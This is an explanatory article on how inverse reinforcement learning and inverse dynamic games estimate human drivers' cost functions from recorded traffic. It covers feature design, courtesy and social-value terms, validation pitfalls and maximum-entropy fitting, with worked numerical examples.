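# Inferring Other Road Users' Objectives from Their Driving: Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Dynamic Games

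## What it means to infer a driver's objective

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for estimating a decision-maker's objective from a record of what it did. Inverse dynamic games extend the idea to several decision-makers who react to one another. In road traffic, both use recordings of moving vehicles to estimate a formula for each driver that scores every possible way of driving by how much that driver would dislike it. Researchers in automated driving work on these methods because an automated vehicle has to anticipate the people it shares the road with, and they mostly don't tell it what they want.

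Suppose a driver is doing 120 km/h in the right lane of a motorway and closing on a truck doing 90. A faster car is coming up from behind in the left lane. She has perhaps five seconds to choose between braking and settling in behind the truck, pulling out at once and making the faster car slow down, or accelerating first and pulling out with more room. If she pulls out at once, she probably cares more about keeping her speed than about inconveniencing a stranger. If she brakes, her reason is much less clear. She might be courteous, dislike tight gaps, be in no hurry, plan to take an exit 800 metres ahead, or have failed to see that the gap was big enough.

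The *state* is each car's position, heading and speed at one moment. The *control inputs* are the steering and acceleration a driver uses to change the state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and inputs over time. The *objective*, or *cost function*, is a formula that gives every possible trajectory a score, and researchers assume that the driver picks the trajectory with the lowest score. (Computer scientists often flip the sign and speak of a *reward function* that the driver maximises.) The formula is usually a sum of *features*, which are measurable quantities such as the squared difference between actual and desired speed, each multiplied by a *weight* that sets how much it counts. The researcher chooses the features and usually has to infer the weights.

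### From objective to motion and back

The *forward problem* is to find the motion that follows from drivers' objectives, and the *inverse problem* is to find the objectives that would have produced an observed motion. Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*, illustrate both with five cars on a highway, whose drivers each have preferences about speed, acceleration and closeness to other cars. A driver who wants to hold her speed has to overtake the slower vehicles ahead, and by changing lanes she may force a faster driver behind her to slow down. Their formulation allows for this conflict because each player's cost can depend on the state of the whole scene. In their smallest example, which has two players, that state consists of eight numbers (two coordinates and two velocities for each player).

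The case of one driver on an empty road, travelling slower than she would like, can be solved by hand. Let x be her speed minus her desired speed, and u her acceleration. Suppose she minimizes the total of q·x² + u² over time, where q is the weight on speed error and the weight on acceleration is fixed at one. The forward problem is to find her acceleration given q, and optimal control theory gives u = −√q·x. If q = 0.04, she accelerates at 0.2 m/s² for each m/s of shortfall, so a driver who is 5 m/s too slow starts at 1 m/s² and eases off as she nears her desired speed. The inverse problem is to find q given her driving. An observer who measures a ratio of 0.2 between acceleration and shortfall squares it to get q = 0.04.

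In this toy example, the observer needs to know the desired speed, which is itself part of the driver's objective; Peters and colleagues treat it as one of the things to estimate. Also, only the ratio of the two weights affects the driving. Doubling both leaves the driving unchanged, which is why the weight on acceleration had to be fixed beforehand. With several cars and realistic steering, no such formula exists, and a computer has to search both for the driving that an objective produces and for the objective that explains observed driving.

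### Where the idea came from

The inverse problem entered control engineering through Kalman's *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964). Engineers normally chose a performance index (their term for an objective) and derived the best control law from it. Kalman took the control law as given and asked for all the performance indices under which it would be optimal. He could answer completely only for a linear system with constant coefficients, a linear and constant control law, measurable state variables, a quadratic cost and a single control input. From the start, the answer was a set of objectives that was not guaranteed to be small.

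Within about a year, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) had applied the method to people. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, they took published mathematical models of people using a control to cancel an error on a display, and calculated the weights under which each person's behaviour would be optimal. For the simplest model, the weight on error was K(K + 2a), where K is how strongly the operator responds to error and a is a decay rate in the system. When a is zero, this reduces to the squaring rule from the empty-road example.

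The weights showed little consistency, and some were negative, which taken literally means that the operator wanted more of that kind of error. Obermayer and Muckler rightly didn't believe this. Their data came from very few people, the method had to ignore reaction time, and the operators may have been responding to some quantity that the fitted models left out. In one case, they got an acceptable objective by adding such a quantity to the model, with a moderate weight in the control law. They also suspected that vague instructions had left researchers with data from "various different subjects doing various different tasks at their own whimsy". Most of these difficulties (a missing quantity, a wrong formula, people who pursue different things) appear again in work on driving sixty years later.

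Machine learning researchers took up the question separately. Stuart Russell posed it in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and two years later he and Andrew Ng presented algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to learn skills from experts and to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is maximising. They also identified the main difficulty, *degeneracy*, which means that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere and any behaviour is optimal. To choose among these functions, Ng and Russell preferred a reward that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. They called this a heuristic. A driver's real preferences need not be the ones that make her choices look most clear-cut.

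Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, treat inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning as two names for one problem. Early reinforcement-learning work mostly dealt with finite sets of states and actions, while control engineers worked with smooth, continuous motion, which suits a car better. An important later step was the maximum-entropy model, which allows for imperfect drivers by making a trajectory exponentially less probable as its cost rises. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* developed this model for real navigation and driving data.

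All of this work concerned one decision-maker at a time. The extension to several took shape around 2017, and Molloy, Inga Charaja and colleagues (2022) describe in *Inverse Optimal Control and Inverse Noncooperative Dynamic Game Theory* how they came to work on it. A group in Australia was studying the manoeuvres of birds, hoping to use them to design the behaviour of autonomous aircraft. A group in Karlsruhe was studying people who share control with a machine, starting with car drivers. The two groups presented similar papers at the same congress in 2017 and began working together. In December of that year, *Inverse noncooperative differential games* (2017) proposed three ways to recover the players' cost parameters from a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own, and compared them in simulation. Some early methods covered only two players,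 or only zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019) already cited initial extensions to any number of players. This was the important extension for traffic, where more than two drivers can interact and one driver's gain need not be another's loss.

### Why predicted paths may not be enough

An automated vehicle can forecast where each car will go without inferring its driver's objective, and much of the time that is enough. But suppose the vehicle takes the place of the driver behind the truck and has to decide whether to pull out. A forecast might have the faster car in the left lane continue at 135 km/h and pass. That single predicted path assumes the automated vehicle stays in its lane, so it doesn't show what the other driver would do *if the vehicle pulled out*. With an estimate of that driver's objective, the vehicle can add its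 own manoeuvre to the scene, solve the forward problem again and predict whether the other driver would brake early, brake late or close the gap.

The same weakness affects the simulators used to test automated vehicles. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that popular platforms typically move the surrounding cars by simple rules or by replaying recorded trajectories. A replayed car follows its recorded path whatever the vehicle under test does, even if that vehicle is in the way.

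Economists make a closely related argument, which Rawat and Rust (2026) present alongside the machine-learning one in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has hardly varied, so a statistical summary of what Danes bought gives little idea of what they would buy under a much lower tax. Researchers instead estimated buyers' preferences from choices made under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on petrol, could make most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. Forecasts about a tax that has not been levied and a lane change that has not been made both depend on preferences staying the same when circumstances change.

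*Imitation learning* is a serious alternative. It trains a model to copy the link between situation and action directly, without assuming that the driver optimises anything. Rahmani and colleagues point out that such a model also reacts to what the other cars do if the simulator queries it again at every step, so a vehicle can predict how somebody will respond without inferring an objective. Where the training data contain many similar encounters, imitation may well predict the response, and it needs fewer assumptions. Rawat and Rust similarly concede that in economics, when past policy has varied enough, a summary of behaviour can support some predictions about policy changes. The case for inferring objectives is strongest in situations unlike those in the training data, and it depends on people continuing to pursue the same things there.

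Work on route choice offers some evidence that the approach can work at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its model had 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. This is encouraging, but choosing a road is less pressured than choosing a gap between two cars, so it settles little about motorway driving. The project does suggest why researchers infer the trade-offs instead of specifying them by hand. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example of a task where even people who do it every day may find it hard to specify exactly how they weigh their different wishes against one another.

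### Three tests of success

The claim that a method "learns drivers' objectives" can mean different things, depending on how its developers checked it. This section distinguishes three checks.

*Recovery* means getting back weights that the researcher already knows. The researcher chooses objectives, solves the forward problem to produce artificial traffic, adds measurement noise, and runs the inverse method on the result. Peters and colleagues tested their method this way in several traffic scenarios and report estimates close to the true objectives. *Reproduction* means putting the inferred objective back into the forward problem, starting from the same state as a recording, and checking whether the simulated car moves as the recorded one did. This test needs only the recording, which can be of real people. *Prediction* makes the same comparison in situations not used in the estimation,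 such as denser traffic or a car that suddenly cuts in.

Recovering known weights from simulated drivers is a fair check on the mathematics and the software, because a method that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to work elsewhere. But simulated drivers have the assumed features and follow the assumed choice rule because the researcher built them that way, and a real driver may care about something that isn't on the list. Researchers can't repeat the test on real drivers, because nobody knows their true weights. Many methods compute a *residual*, which measures how far the recorded motion is from satisfying the mathematical conditions of optimality, but a small residual can't replace the test. *Trustworthiness of Optimality Condition Violation in Inverse Optimal Control Methods* (2024) concludes that methods of this kind cannot validate an optimal-control model of an unknown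 agent such as a human, and illustrates the problem with two human-operated mobile robots that avoid each other.

A model can also reproduce the motion and still have the wrong objective. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm allows for this. It learns to perform nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own objective, even though it may never recover that objective. With several players, more than one set of cost functions normally leads to the same equilibrium, and Inga, Bischoff and colleagues give a method for finding them all in *Solution Sets for Inverse Non-Cooperative Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*. The models that produced the negative weights of 1965 also fitted the operators' movements well enough to satisfy the investigators who published them, but the inferred objectives were hard to believe.

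An inferred objective can be wrong and still predict the driver's motion correctly, and sometimes the error doesn't matter. Doubling every weight in an objective never changes the driver's behaviour, so a vehicle whose estimates were all twice the true weights would predict perfectly. To plan a lane change, the vehicle needs accurate predictions. Recovering the true objective matters mainly to someone who wants to know what the driver values.

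Other errors stay hidden until the situation changes. On the empty road, q = 0.04 reproduces the driver's acceleration exactly, but the recording contains no information about how much she minds being close to a truck. Any weight on distance, from zero to enormous, fits equally well, and once a truck appears, that weight may determine what she does. The driver who braked behind the truck is a harder case because several explanations fit the braking itself. When the left lane clears, she should pull out if she braked out of courtesy, but stay where she is if she braked for her exit. A model based on either explanation reproduces the braking, but at most one of them correctly predicts what she does next.

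Prediction is difficult to test properly because held-out recordings may contain hardly anything new if they come from the same stretch of road, with the same sort of traffic, as the rest of the data. Rahmani and colleagues list validity under intervention (whether simulated drivers respond credibly to something that did not happen in the data) among the requirements that earlier surveys of the field had left unaddressed. If the driver behind the truck braked, the recording shows how the faster car went past her, but not how its driver would have reacted had she pulled out.

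## How a driver's objective is written as a formula

The driver on the empty road had an objective with two terms, one for speed error and one for acceleration. In traffic she needs more terms, but researchers usually keep the same form, a weighted sum of features f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, added up over all the time steps of the trajectory:

cost = Σₜ [w₁·f₁(t) + w₂·f₂(t) + w₃·f₃(t) + …]

The weights determine how the driver trades one term off against another. With the earlier values (0.04 on squared speed error, 1 on squared acceleration), driving 5 m/s too slowly adds a penalty of 0.04 × 25 = 1 for each second it lasts, the same as accelerating at 1 m/s² for a second.

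The driver is now behind the truck again and wants to hold 120 km/h. If she brakes at 2 m/s² to the truck's 90 km/h and follows it, the braking and lost speed give a penalty of about 37 over ten seconds. If she changes lanes at constant speed, moving four metres sideways in four seconds, the penalty is about 4, with sideways acceleration weighted the same as braking. On these features alone, she should change lanes. If a recording shows her braking, some other feature has to account for the difference of 33. If the list contains no such feature, the fitting procedure can only distort the weights of the listed features.

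A weighted sum also keeps the trade-offs between its terms constant. If a driver tolerates harder braking when she is late for work, the model must use a different set of weights for those mornings.

### Speed, comfort and lane position

The usual feature for speed is (v − v_d)², where v is the actual speed and v_d the desired one. Squaring penalizes large errors disproportionately, so driving 20 km/h below the desired speed carries four times the penalty of driving 10 km/h below it. It also penalizes driving 10 km/h too fast and 10 km/h too slow equally, though most drivers probably don't see them as equally bad.

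*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) represents comfort with squared acceleration, using separate features for the direction of travel and for sideways motion. It also uses squared *jerk*, ((aₜ − aₜ₋₁)/Δt)², where jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes and Δt is the time step. A driver who brakes steadily at 2 m/s² is penalized for acceleration the whole time, but for jerk only when she presses and releases the pedal.

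A formula for lane position has to favour a particular position. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, use e^(−c(y − y_c)²), where y is the car's sideways position and y_c is the centre of the lane. They work with rewards, so this feature is highest, at 1, in the centre of the lane and falls off to either side. With their c of 0.14, the feature is 3% lower for a car half a metre off centre and 43% lower for a car on the marking of a four-metre lane. They use the same formula for the edge of the road, centred half a lane width outside the outermost marking.

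The formula for a driver who is changing lanes can include a cost that falls as she nears the target lane. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) uses e^(d/w), where d is the distance to the target lane and w is the lane width. This cost is about 2.7 when the car is one lane width away and drops to 1 on arrival. A researcher who includes such a feature has already decided that the driver wants to change lanes, so the weights describe only how she does it. The features in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also include a short-term goal of this kind, as well as a feature for people's tendency to go along with the surrounding traffic when it is dense.

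These quantities have different units, so their raw weights are hard to compare. Wu and colleagues divide each feature by its largest value in the data so that it lies between 0 and 1. However, each weight then depends partly on the most extreme manoeuvre recorded.

### Closeness to other cars

The simplest proximity features use distance alone. Sun and colleagues add up e^(−d) over the surrounding cars. If d is in metres, a car 1 metre away contributes 0.37, a car 5 metres away 0.007, and a car 10 metres away almost nothing. Siebinga and colleagues use a bell curve centred on the other vehicle, with a standard deviation of 15 metres along the road and 1.4 metres across it. A truck whose centre is 15 metres ahead in the same lane counts for 61% of the maximum, and one 30 metres ahead for 14%. A car alongside in the next lane, four metres away, counts for less than 2%.

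Neither formula contains the speed of the other car. Suppose our driver is doing 120 km/h, 50 metres behind a truck. If the truck is doing 90, she will hit it in 6 seconds unless one of them changes speed or steers away. If the truck is also doing 120, she won't hit it. The distance is the same in both cases, but the *time to collision*, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is 6 seconds in the first and infinite in the second. Researchers often use its inverse, which is conveniently zero when the speeds match. The *time gap*, which is the gap divided by her own speed, is 1.5 seconds in both cases. It measures how long she would have if the truck stopped instantly.

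Siebinga and colleagues used these two times to evaluate a model's driving but did not include them in the objective. The objective's collision feature used only distance, and the simulated drivers changed lanes at shorter times to collision than the people they had learned from.

Wu and colleagues account for speed indirectly. They assume both cars will keep their current speeds for the next second, find the smallest distance d between them during that second, and use e^(−d) as the feature. For merging, they add a second version in which d is the difference between the two cars' distances to the point where their paths meet. If one car is 20 metres from that point and the other is 21, this feature is high even though the cars may be far apart, because at similar speeds they will arrive at almost the same time.

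### What the modeller decides beforehand

The researcher fixes much of the formula, such as the driver's desired speed, before an inverse method estimates the weights. Wu and colleagues set desired speed to the speed limit, as did Sun and colleagues. Siebinga and colleagues used each driver's highest recorded speed, because their recordings came from German motorways, some of which have no limit. That speed may be lower than the driver wants if she is stuck in traffic for the whole recording, which lasts about 14 seconds per vehicle on average.

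The choice of desired speed changes the inferred weight. If our driver really wants 130 km/h but her recorded maximum is 120, the model understates what she gains by overtaking. Holding 120 instead of settling at 90 reduces her squared speed error by 116 m²/s² when measured from 130, but by only 69 when measured from 120. With 120 as the desired speed, the weight on speed therefore has to be 1.7 times as large to explain the same decision. Siebinga and colleagues' procedure found no weights at all for 2,302 of 5,581 lane changes, and in nearly all of these cases it seemed to be moving towards a weight that *rewarded* deviation from the desired speed. They suggest that a desired speed taken from the recorded maximum may be unsuitable for real traffic, but add that forcing the weight to keep its sign might have prevented the failures.

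The planning horizon is how far ahead the model assumes a driver looks when she evaluates her objective. Siebinga and colleagues, who rebuilt a model from an earlier vehicle controller, used five video frames, or 0.2 seconds. A car at the average speed in their data travels six metres in that time. This horizon is too short for a driver approaching a slower truck to brake in anticipation, because the gap shrinks by less than two metres in 0.2 seconds. She slows only if some feature already penalises her current position. The collision feature is 15 metres wide, which probably makes up for some of the missing foresight.

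Vehicle dynamics are the rules for how inputs change the state. Siebinga and colleagues ignored heading and treated each car as a point that can move in any direction. Such a point can slide sideways, which a real car can't, so they capped its acceleration at the extremes found in the recordings. The forward limit was 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. No ordinary car can accelerate that fast, so the figure is presumably a measurement error.

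Siebinga and colleagues also had to choose the widths of the collision and lane features. They started from a visual comparison with the road, tried 36 combinations of widths on 15 recorded lane changes, and counted how often the simulated car behaved sensibly. Two combinations tied, so they kept the one that contained their initial guess. This method is reasonable, but different widths would give different weights, and the width describes how the driver feels about distance as much as the weight does.

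Researchers also differ on how much driving one set of weights should describe. Wu and colleagues estimate a single set for a whole collection of drivers and call the result an average, while Siebinga and colleagues estimate a separate set for every lane change. Some preferences are not represented as features. Wu and colleagues compare the recorded driving only with alternatives that avoid a collision, so their model treats safety partly as a restriction on what the driver can consider, and that part has no weight to infer.

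### Different weights in different situations

With so many candidate features, a researcher needs a way to decide which ones suit which kind of driving. Naumann, Sun and colleagues (2020) used inverse reinforcement learning to address this question in *Analyzing the Suitability of Cost Functions for Explaining and Imitating Human Driving*, which Wu and colleagues cite as an extensive study of feature selection.

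Wu and colleagues' results show how much the weights can depend on the situation. They used recordings of 113 cars that drove through one American roundabout without interacting with anyone, and of 233 pairs of cars at another, in which one car was merging and the other was already on the roundabout. They scaled the weights so that acceleration along the direction of travel always has a weight of 1.

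| Feature | Driving freely | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration along the road | 1 | 1 |
| Jerk | 0.363 | 0.007 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Speed error | 0.14 | 0.102 |
| Predicted distance to the other car | – | 0.007 |
| Predicted difference in distance to the meeting point | – | 0.022 |

The weight on jerk is about fifty times smaller in merging. Wu and colleagues conclude that people who are interacting care less about jerk and more about who reaches the meeting point when, which is plausible because a merging driver may have to brake or accelerate suddenly. But the difference could also have other causes. The merging data come from different drivers at a different roundabout, and the merging model has two extra features that can account for some of what jerk explained before. The fitting procedure also includes a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. I'd be especially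 wary of taking the sideways figures literally, since they imply that people going round a roundabout hardly mind being pushed sideways.

Sometimes the feature list rules out a whole kind of manoeuvre. Siebinga and colleagues left out all lane changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and none of the four features (speed, lane position, road edge, collision) accounts for this. An objective fitted to our driver as she overtakes the truck would keep her in the left lane indefinitely.

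A neural network can learn the features instead of relying on hand-picked ones. Wu and colleagues compared their method, which uses hand-picked features, with guided cost learning, which uses a neural network. On freely driven trajectories from the same roundabout that were held back from training, guided cost learning's predictions were off by 3.73 metres on average, and their method's by 0.21 metres. At a new location, the errors were 46.7 and 0.74 metres. They acknowledge that 80 training trajectories may have been far too few for a neural network, so the comparison mostly shows that hand-picked features are useful when data are scarce.

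### Concern for other drivers

Every feature so far concerns the driver's own trip. If she brakes behind the truck to let the faster car past, a purely selfish objective has to explain it by her dislike of tight gaps. Sun and colleagues add a term for courtesy. They developed it for an automated car planning around a person, but it applies equally to a human driver:

cost = own cost + λ · max(0, other's cost − other's baseline cost)

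The number λ is the weight on courtesy. The baseline is what the other driver's cost would have been in some better situation, so the term measures the inconvenience she causes him. If pulling out raises the faster driver's cost from 1 to 3, the term adds 2λ to her own cost. It does not lower her cost if she makes him better off than the baseline. Sun and colleagues justify this asymmetry by citing the finding from behavioural economics that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

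The choice of baseline can change who goes first. Sun and colleagues consider three baselines: the automated car is absent, it does everything it can to help, or it carries on as before. In one simulation, a person wants to turn right while the automated car approaches from the left. With either of the first two baselines, the automated car slows down and lets the person go. With the third, it goes first, because the person would have had to wait anyway and so loses nothing.

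To see whether people drive this way, Sun and colleagues took 153 left lane changes from the NGSIM video recordings of traffic on Interstate 80 in California. They estimated the weights from 100 of them, once with the courtesy term and once without, and tested both versions on the other 53. The trajectories simulated with the courtesy term were closer to the real ones than those simulated without it.

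Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express the same idea with an angle. Psychologists use *social value orientation* to describe how a person divides rewards between herself and somebody else. For two drivers, the utility that driver 1 maximises is

utility = cos(φ) · own reward + sin(φ) · other's reward

At φ = 0, a driver is egoistic and counts only her own reward. At 45 degrees she is prosocial and weighs both drivers' rewards equally, and at 90 degrees she is altruistic and ignores her own. At −45 degrees she is competitive and gains from the other driver's loss.

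Suppose yielding makes her worse off by 1 and the other driver better off by 2. Her utility then changes by −cos(φ) + 2·sin(φ), which is positive when tan(φ) is greater than 0.5, so she yields if her angle φ is above about 27 degrees. The change is −0.26 at 20 degrees, so she keeps going, and +0.71 at 45 degrees, so she yields. In general, for angles between 0 and 90 degrees, she yields when tan(φ) is greater than her loss divided by the other driver's gain.

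Dividing the formula by cos(φ) turns the other driver's reward into one more feature, with weight tan(φ). Unlike courtesy, this feature has no baseline. In the same example, a courteous driver yields when λ is above 0.5 if the baseline already includes the other driver's 2. If the baseline is that she carries on as before, she doesn't yield however large λ is, because carrying on causes him no loss.

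Schwarting and colleagues learned the reward functions from NGSIM data and then estimated each driver's angle from the car's motion. For each candidate angle, they computed the trajectory a driver with that angle would follow, and gave the angle a higher likelihood the closer this trajectory was to the observed one. They also derived a version based on the maximum-entropy model.

They tested the method on 92 motorway merges. The baseline was a model in which each driver plans alone and treats the other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Compared with this baseline, modelling the drivers as egoistic players in a game reduced the mean squared error in predicted position by 5%. The reduction was 18% with the best constant angle for each encounter and 25% with an angle re-estimated during the encounter, so most of the gain came from the angle. A 25% reduction in squared error corresponds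 to a useful reduction of about 13% in the typical distance error.

### Concern or a spare parameter?

A better fit to the training data proves very little here because, as Sun and colleagues note, an extra parameter would improve the fit regardless. Testing on 53 held-out lane changes addresses this problem, since a term that only fitted noise shouldn't help with new drivers.

The held-out test can't show whether the term measures courtesy. Adding it cut the weight on speed error by a factor of about 100 and raised the weight on jerk by about as much, so the inferred preferences for speed and comfort depend heavily on whether the formula includes courtesy. Self-interest could also explain the result, since a driver who leaves room for the car behind may simply not want it to hit her. The selfish model could barely express this if its distances were in metres, because e^(−d) is almost zero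 at 10 metres. The courtesy term may have done better because it was the only one that reacted to a car approaching from further back. A fairer test would compare it with a selfish feature for the gap behind, with the same number of parameters.

The angle has more freedom than the courtesy weight because Schwarting and colleagues estimate it separately for each encounter and, in their best model, keep updating it during the encounter. If the recent angle helps predict the next few seconds, the gain is more than curve-fitting. But another continually updated parameter, such as the driver's preferred gap, might also help, and none of the four models compared includes such an alternative.

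The estimated angles can also change within seconds, which is odd for a measure of personality. In one merge, a driver in the main lane looks egoistic after two seconds, prosocial after five, when he drops back to make room, and egoistic again once the other car is in. He may have become kinder for a few seconds, or he may have taken that long to notice the other car. His return to egoism could also be an artefact of the estimation. When Schwarting and colleagues simulated a driver with a constant angle of 80 degrees, their estimate was good while the two cars were interacting but drifted from the true value afterwards, when his driving no longer affected anyone.

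They also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of. A negative angle literally means that a driver would give up some of her own reward to make a stranger worse off. I think it is more likely that a merging driver badly needs the gap because her lane is about to end, and that the reward function understates this need. The estimated angle then compensates for the error, much as the 1965 weights turned negative when the models left something out. The same problem can make drivers look kinder than they are. If our driver was going to slow down anyway, and yielding reduces her reward by only 0.2 instead of 1, the threshold drops from 27 degrees to about 6, and we learn almost nothing about her from seeing her yield.

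Better evidence of concern for others would come from drivers who give way to their own real disadvantage when there is no risk of a collision, for example by letting someone out of a side street into a slow queue. It would also help to follow the same driver through many encounters and check whether her angle stays roughly the same, but cameras above a single stretch of motorway usually record her only once.

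## Estimating one driver's objective with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Once researchers have chosen the features, they need to estimate the weights. The maximum-entropy model converts costs into probabilities, so drivers usually take the lower-cost option but sometimes don't. This allows for drivers who choose differently in the same situation. Suppose ten drivers come up behind the same truck in the same traffic, and nine change lane while one stays behind. If drivers always took the lowest-cost option, no single set of weights could explain both choices unless their costs were tied, and a tie wouldn't explain why nine drivers chose the same way.

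### From costs to probabilities

Under the model, the probability of a trajectory ξ is

P(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−C(ξ′))

C(ξ) is the trajectory's cost, the weighted sum of its features. Z, the *normalising sum* or *partition function*, adds up the same exponential for every trajectory ξ′ the driver could have chosen from the same starting point, so that the probabilities total 1.

For example, a driver behind a truck might choose between staying there and changing lanes based on two features, the speed she loses and her closeness to other cars. Staying scores (2, 0) and changing lanes scores (0, 1). If both weights are 1, the weighted sums are 2 for staying and 1 for changing lanes. The exponentials of their negatives are 0.135 and 0.368, so the model predicts that 0.368/(0.135 + 0.368), or 73%, of drivers change lanes.

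The probabilities depend only on the difference in cost between the options. A difference of 1 gives the lower-cost option a probability of 73%, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and a difference of 5 gives it over 99%. Levine and Koltun describe such a driver as more predictable when the stakes are high and more random when the options are about equally good. Doubling both weights therefore raises the predicted share of lane changes from 73% to 88%, whereas it wouldn't change a perfect driver's choice. Wu and colleagues represent how consistently a driver picks the better option as a separate number that multiplies the whole reward, and then set it to 1. This loses nothing, because the data only reveal the product of that number and the weights. Large estimated weights may therefore mean that the driver cares a great deal or just makes few mistakes.

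The name "maximum entropy" comes from the usual justification for the exponential distribution over trajectories. Researchers require the distribution's average features to equal the observed averages. Many distributions normally meet that condition, so researchers choose the one with the highest entropy, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes as being as random as possible in every other respect. This distribution has the exponential form, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out.

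Suppose drivers have a third option, which is to follow the truck for a few seconds and then change lane, and that this scores (1, 0.5). If nine drivers change lane immediately and one stays behind the truck, their average features are (0.2, 0.9). If eight change immediately and two change late, the averages are the same. The maximum-entropy distribution with these averages has 83% of drivers changing immediately, 15% changing late and just under 3% staying, which matches neither group. The fitting procedure uses only the average features, so it returns the same weights for both groups. To make the model distinguish them, a researcher has to add a feature whose average differs between the two groups.

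### Fitting the weights

With the two original options, the standard procedure looks for the weights under which the recorded choices were most probable. Taking logarithms turns the product of the drivers' probabilities into a sum:

log-likelihood = Σᵢ [−w·f(ξᵢ) − log Zᵢ]

Here w·f(ξᵢ) is the cost of what driver i did. The first term improves when the recorded driving is cheap, and the second gets worse when the alternatives are cheap too. Differentiating with respect to the weights gives, for the average driver,

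gradient = expected features − observed features

If the model expects drivers to lose more speed than they really did, it has underestimated how much they mind losing speed, and that weight should go up. (Papers that work with rewards have the opposite sign.)

At weights (1, 1), the model predicts an average speed loss of 0.54 and an average closeness of 0.73, while the ten drivers averaged 0.2 and 0.9. The gradient is therefore about (0.34, −0.17). Adding it to the weights gives (1.34, 0.83), at which the model predicts 86% lane changes. With further steps, the prediction approaches 90% and the weights approach about (1.48, 0.76). When the cost is a weighted sum, the log-likelihood is *concave*, so the climb cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

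The likelihood can still have a flat ridge. The model predicts 90% whenever 2w₁ − w₂ = ln 9, or about 2.2, so a whole line of weight pairs fits these ten drivers equally well. Gradient ascent from (0, 0) ends at (0.88, −0.44), which would mean that drivers enjoy being close to other cars. Researchers often add a small penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting, but the usual squared penalty would favour the same odd answer, because it is the point on the line closest to zero. If they also forbid negative weights, they get (1.10, 0), which would mean that drivers don't mind closeness at all.

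### Too many alternatives to add up

The normalising sum had two terms in this example. A five-second trajectory in steps of 0.1 seconds consists of 50 steering values and 50 acceleration values. If each of these 100 numbers could take only ten values, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible trajectories, and the procedure must recompute the sum over all of them every time the weights change.

Early methods avoided listing trajectories by dividing the possible states into cells and working out the probabilities cell by cell, but the number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of cars. Describing two cars on a road takes eight numbers, which at ten values each makes 100 million cells, and five cars need 10²⁰. When Levine and Koltun tried the older maximum-entropy method on a simulated robot arm, it became unworkable with more than two joints.

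### Approximating the cost near the recording

Levine and Koltun's own remedy, published in 2012, replaces the true cost with a quadratic function that has the same value, slope and curvature at the recorded trajectory. The exponential of a negative quadratic is a bell curve, and the area under a bell curve has a known formula, so there is nothing left to add up. Written for costs, their approximation is

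log-likelihood ≈ −½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|H| − (d/2) log 2π

where g is the slope of the cost with respect to the driver's inputs, H is the matrix of its curvatures, |H| is the determinant of that matrix, and d is the number of inputs. The g term is best when the recording lies at the bottom of a valley, where no small change of steering or acceleration would have lowered the cost. The |H| term favours steep valleys. It also excludes the trivial objective that troubled Ng and Russell, in which nothing matters. With all weights at zero the slope is zero, as it should be, but so is the curvature, and the logarithm falls to minus infinity.

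In a small example, a driver is 5 m/s too slow and picks one acceleration u for the next second. Her cost is q·(5 − u)² + u², and she picks u = 1 m/s². The slope of the cost at her choice is zero if q = 0.25. The approximation puts the best estimate slightly higher, at 0.27, because a larger q makes the cost rise more steeply around its minimum, which makes her exact choice more probable.

The formula can fail if the cost under the trial weights curves downwards in some direction around the recorded trajectory, because the logarithm may then be undefined. Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that curves the cost upwards everywhere, start with a large enough weight on it, and reduce that weight to zero during the fit. Calculating the formula directly takes time that grows with the cube of the trajectory's length. They make the time proportional to the length by treating the vehicle's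 response to its inputs as linear, so a recording twice as long takes twice the time instead of eight times.

The approximation considers only small variations on what the driver did. Following the truck and changing lanes are near separate local optima, so a fit around a lane change can show how she likes to change lanes but doesn't use the fact that she chose not to stay behind. Levine and Koltun see this as an advantage, because a skilled driver may take every turn perfectly on a badly chosen route. In a navigation task with a known reward, their method learned the right behaviour from examples that were good only locally, while the older maximum-entropy method failed however many examples it had. They acknowledge that methods that assume each example is the best overall choice can learn more from it when the assumption holds. Knowing why a driver changed lanes instead of staying behind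 is most of what one needs to predict whether she will change lanes at all.

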